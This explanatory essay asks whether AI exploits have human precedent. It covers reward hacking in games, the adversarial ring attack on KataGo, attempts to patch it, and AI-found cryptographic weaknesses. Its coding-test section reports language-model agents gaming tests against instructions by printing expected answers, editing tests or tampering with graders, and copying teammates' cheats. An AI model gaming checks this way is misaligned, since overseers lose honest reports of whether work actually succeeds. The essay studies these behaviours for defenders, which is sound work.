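Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is the use of an exploit to earn reward. Designers often can't measure what they want, so they reward something close to it. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's score as its reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, yet it scored on average 20% more than human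 players.

The score in CoastRunners was flawed, but in other cases the score is reasonable and the simulated world lets a program do something nobody planned. In the best-known example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of agents learned by playing against each other in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. One team earned rewards for staying hidden, and the other for finding the hiders.

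At first the playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and kept running away. The researchers added a boundary and a penalty for crossing it. The hiders then learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls, as the researchers had hoped. But the seekers also learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the outer wall.

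None of these agents had human games to copy, so their exploits did not come from human play. The exploits are less exotic in the other senses of "non-human". Running out of bounds is an old trick. Riding on boxes had probably not been recorded before, but a curious programmer might have found it by playing with the simulator for an afternoon. Once the researchers had watched each exploit, they could explain it in a sentence.

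In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make every creature on the screen change its appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. People have played NetHack since 1987 and know about hallucination, but nobody had considered how it would affect this check.

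Earlier learning methods had missed that exploit in the same environment. The researchers suspected their agent found it by exploring more deeply. If so, a stronger system may find exploits in a test even if weaker systems found none.

Experts can also overlook an exploit because they know so well not to use it. DeepMind trained a controller to hold plasma in place inside a fusion reactor in Switzerland, and the controller stabilised the plasma with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The physicists were amazed that this worked, but they asked the team never to do it again because they feared the mechanical strain would break the machine. Every engineer there knew not to use the coils that way, so nobody had written it down as a rule. The poker program Libratus also used bets that experts had learned to avoid, but in that case the experts were wrong to avoid them.

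Scientists who took part in the work contributed 16 of the collection's 26 accounts, and the rest come from interviews and publications. That makes the details fairly reliable, but the collection can't show how often exploits surprise people, because it includes only surprising ones. It also includes only exploits that somebody noticed and could explain, so the absence of incomprehensible ones is weak evidence that none exist.

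### The attack on KataGo

The best-studied exploit against a superhuman system comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, by finding its weaknesses.

The attacking program started from random play. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but could not read the network's weights.

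A random player would almost never beat KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early, weaker version. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search further before each move.

The first attacker in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" exploited a scoring rule. Under the rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even ones that cannot avoid capture. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo did no search.

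Wang and colleagues blocked this exploit by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The first attacker then lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a second one, which found a more interesting exploit.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a large ring of connected stones. The attacker meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it, which decides the game. Human players handle such positions easily. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before it lost the ring.

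This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play much better than the best humans. Wang and colleagues then let KataGo examine ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, and the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play well, the only kind people had tested it against.

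People could use the exploit once they knew about it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would win almost every game against any opponent. Other players have since used the exploit to beat several more leading Go programs.

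The ring attack had not been recorded before, as far as Wang and colleagues know, and its discoverer did not learn it from people. But it is easy to understand, and people could probably have found it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years without finding it, most likely because they wanted to learn good moves from the program and had no reason to spend months trying bad ones.

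The researchers had expected some weakness to exist, since no computer can play Go perfectly. Similar attacks had already worked on simulated robots and image classifiers. The researchers could draw a method for finding the weakness from these precedents, but could not predict from them that it would involve rings.

The attack also depended on unlimited queries to a copy of KataGo that never changed, which a defender might be able to deny. The search would have been harder against a system that limits queries or changes often. However, the attacker won a few games against two other Go programs without training against them, and Pelrine's version needed no access to a program's network.

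### Why knowing the exploit did not fix it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker became much less effective, losing all 50 of its games against one version from May 2023. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version, using the ring in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

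| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
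| Different type of network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is superhuman from about 64 search steps, so none of these results depended on weakening it. The defences did make attacks harder. For instance, the attacker that used the long, thin ring won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps.

The gift attack was new. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, expecting to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made that capture illegal. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. A person can easily see that these are the same trick, and following the same advice defeats them all. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised against, but that skill didn't carry over reliably to rings of another size or with different stones inside.

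This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to defend AI systems by studying known exploits. A defender who has seen one ring will feel familiar with the whole category, but the system may have learned to resist only some examples of it. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover every attack, though their nine rounds of adversarial training were not enough.

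### Cheating on coding tests

Language models provide the best support for the reassurance. When they cheat on programming tasks, they mostly use tricks that any programmer would recognise and that a student facing an automatic marker could think of. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) lists the usual ones: writing code that works out which answer a test expects and outputs it, changing the tests, and interfering with the grading program.

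Dharna and colleagues report a more technical example from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs much as AlphaEvolve does. One of its programs located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. For decades, people have cheated at video games by changing values in memory.

These tricks probably come from humans, because the models' training text is full of them. Reward training could also have led a model to reinvent some of them, and usually nobody can tell which happened. The evidence is also biased towards familiar cheats, because researchers might mistake an unfamiliar one for a real success.

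Even if every cheat is familiar, that alone is no reason to be reassured. People who write coding tests know that a program can pass by printing the expected answers, and models still pass tests this way. Test writers who know the trick know what to look for, but someone still has to find the weak spot in each of thousands of tests.

#### Catching it from a teammate

Agents can also learn an exploit from each other. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could be honest, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

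Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Marking cheats as rejected did not reliably deter agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record later cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

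Vaid considers two explanations. The record may act as permission to cheat, or it may supply a method the agent would not have thought of. Both seem to play a part. When lone agents read only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although the sentence contained no method. Many agents also copied a rejected cheat, even though a rejected cheat gives no permission.

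The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the bad test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

Copying makes rare discoveries matter more. Suppose 1,000 agents work on similar tasks, and each has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular exploit. At least one will probably find it. If they work separately, the damage will probably be limited to one or two agents. If they share a record and copy as readily as most of Vaid's agents did, a single discovery could spread to most of them. A defender who relies on human precedent could miss an exploit that another agent recorded ten minutes earlier.

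The experiments probably overstate how easily this happens in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task had a faulty test that agents could exploit. The habit also faded in some settings. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after an honest agent sent one message naming the bad test, and to two after a second message.

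### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is a harder test of the reassurance than games or coding tests are. Experts have spent decades attacking the systems people rely on, so if an attack on one has no precedent, that isn't just because nobody looked.

It also suits AI, because some attacks are easy to verify. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code for a complete attack and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A proof that an attack is faster than earlier ones takes experts more work to check, even if the proof is written in Lean.

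Both kinds appeared in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds. The attack covers seven rounds, and the closest full version of AES uses ten. Neither result affected systems in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the AES result sped up an existing line of attack, so specialists knew where to expect progress but not when.

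#### The lattice algorithm

On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, which in these systems has hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. Designers chose these problems because they seemed hard even for quantum computers. Many systems use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient.

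Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly with problem size than an exponential does. Like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, such a result can be a major discovery and still be useless in practice. If an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁵, then at n = 1,024 the old attack needs 2^1,024 steps and the new one needs 2^100,000. The new attack is faster only when n reaches several million.

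The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the real algorithm in similar terms. The algorithm needs vastly more computation to attack the current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice cryptography. The review group expects improvements soon, but nobody knows whether they will reduce the computation needed to attack real systems.

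Cryptographers had partly foreseen this attack. The algorithm exploits the algebraic structure, which they had long suspected might help attackers. In 2016 the designers of a system called Frodo left that structure out for this reason and accepted larger keys. Nobody could have described the attack, but specialists had good reason to expect that any breakthrough would come against structured lattices, and that was enough to design a more cautious system.

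#### The December statement

Less is known about the most alarming findings, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Each company was testing models it had not released when, independently of the other, it discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The models did not create these flaws, which "have always existed". They are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect the new post-quantum standards, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies nevertheless moved the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

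Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models combined known techniques, extended an attack that specialists were already pursuing, or found something with no human source, so these findings can't be used as evidence for any of the three.

We can't be sure that no human had already found the weaknesses the models found, because people who break codes often keep quiet. IBM's designers knew about a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s and kept it secret, and academics published it only around 1990. An intelligence agency may likewise have known about these weaknesses. That would make no difference to most defenders, who can't use a precedent they don't know about.

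### What defenders can infer from human precedent

Human precedent is most useful as a minimum list of exploits to defend against. If people have used a trick, defenders should assume that a language model has learned it and that some agent will eventually try it. Testing a system against every known trick is tedious but possible, and it would catch most of the cheating on coding tests that researchers have described.

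Defenders can infer more from a lack of precedent when people have looked harder for exploits. Go players learned little about KataGo's resistance to deliberately bad play from three years of public use, because hardly anyone had tested it. Decades of failed attacks on a cipher are much better evidence that it is secure. But those attacks were limited by what humans could do, and the December findings show that AI systems can get further.

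Failed attacks by AI systems are becoming a useful addition to the record of failed human attacks. Anthropic reported no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and other results in the same release strengthened the theory behind them. The review group considers this meaningful evidence that mainstream lattice-based systems are secure. That assessment will need updating as models improve, since the NetHack agent found an exploit that earlier agents had missed.

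Defenders can also reduce how much they need to foresee. The fusion team removed the controller's access to the extra coils, which blocked every strategy that used them, including undiscovered ones. The review group recommends combining encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one breakthrough is less likely to defeat them all, and designing systems so that owners can quickly replace a broken scheme. It also recommends basing standards on more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. These measures cost money and reduce performance, and they aren't always available. For example, developers can't protect a Go program by removing legal moves.

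Where researchers have been able to study an exploit, they have usually understood it soon afterwards. That is less reassuring when the exploit can do lasting harm before anyone understands it. KataGo only lost some games, and its developers could add ring positions to its training. But someone who has copied encrypted messages can store them until an attack becomes practical, and replacing the encryption later won't make those messages secret again.
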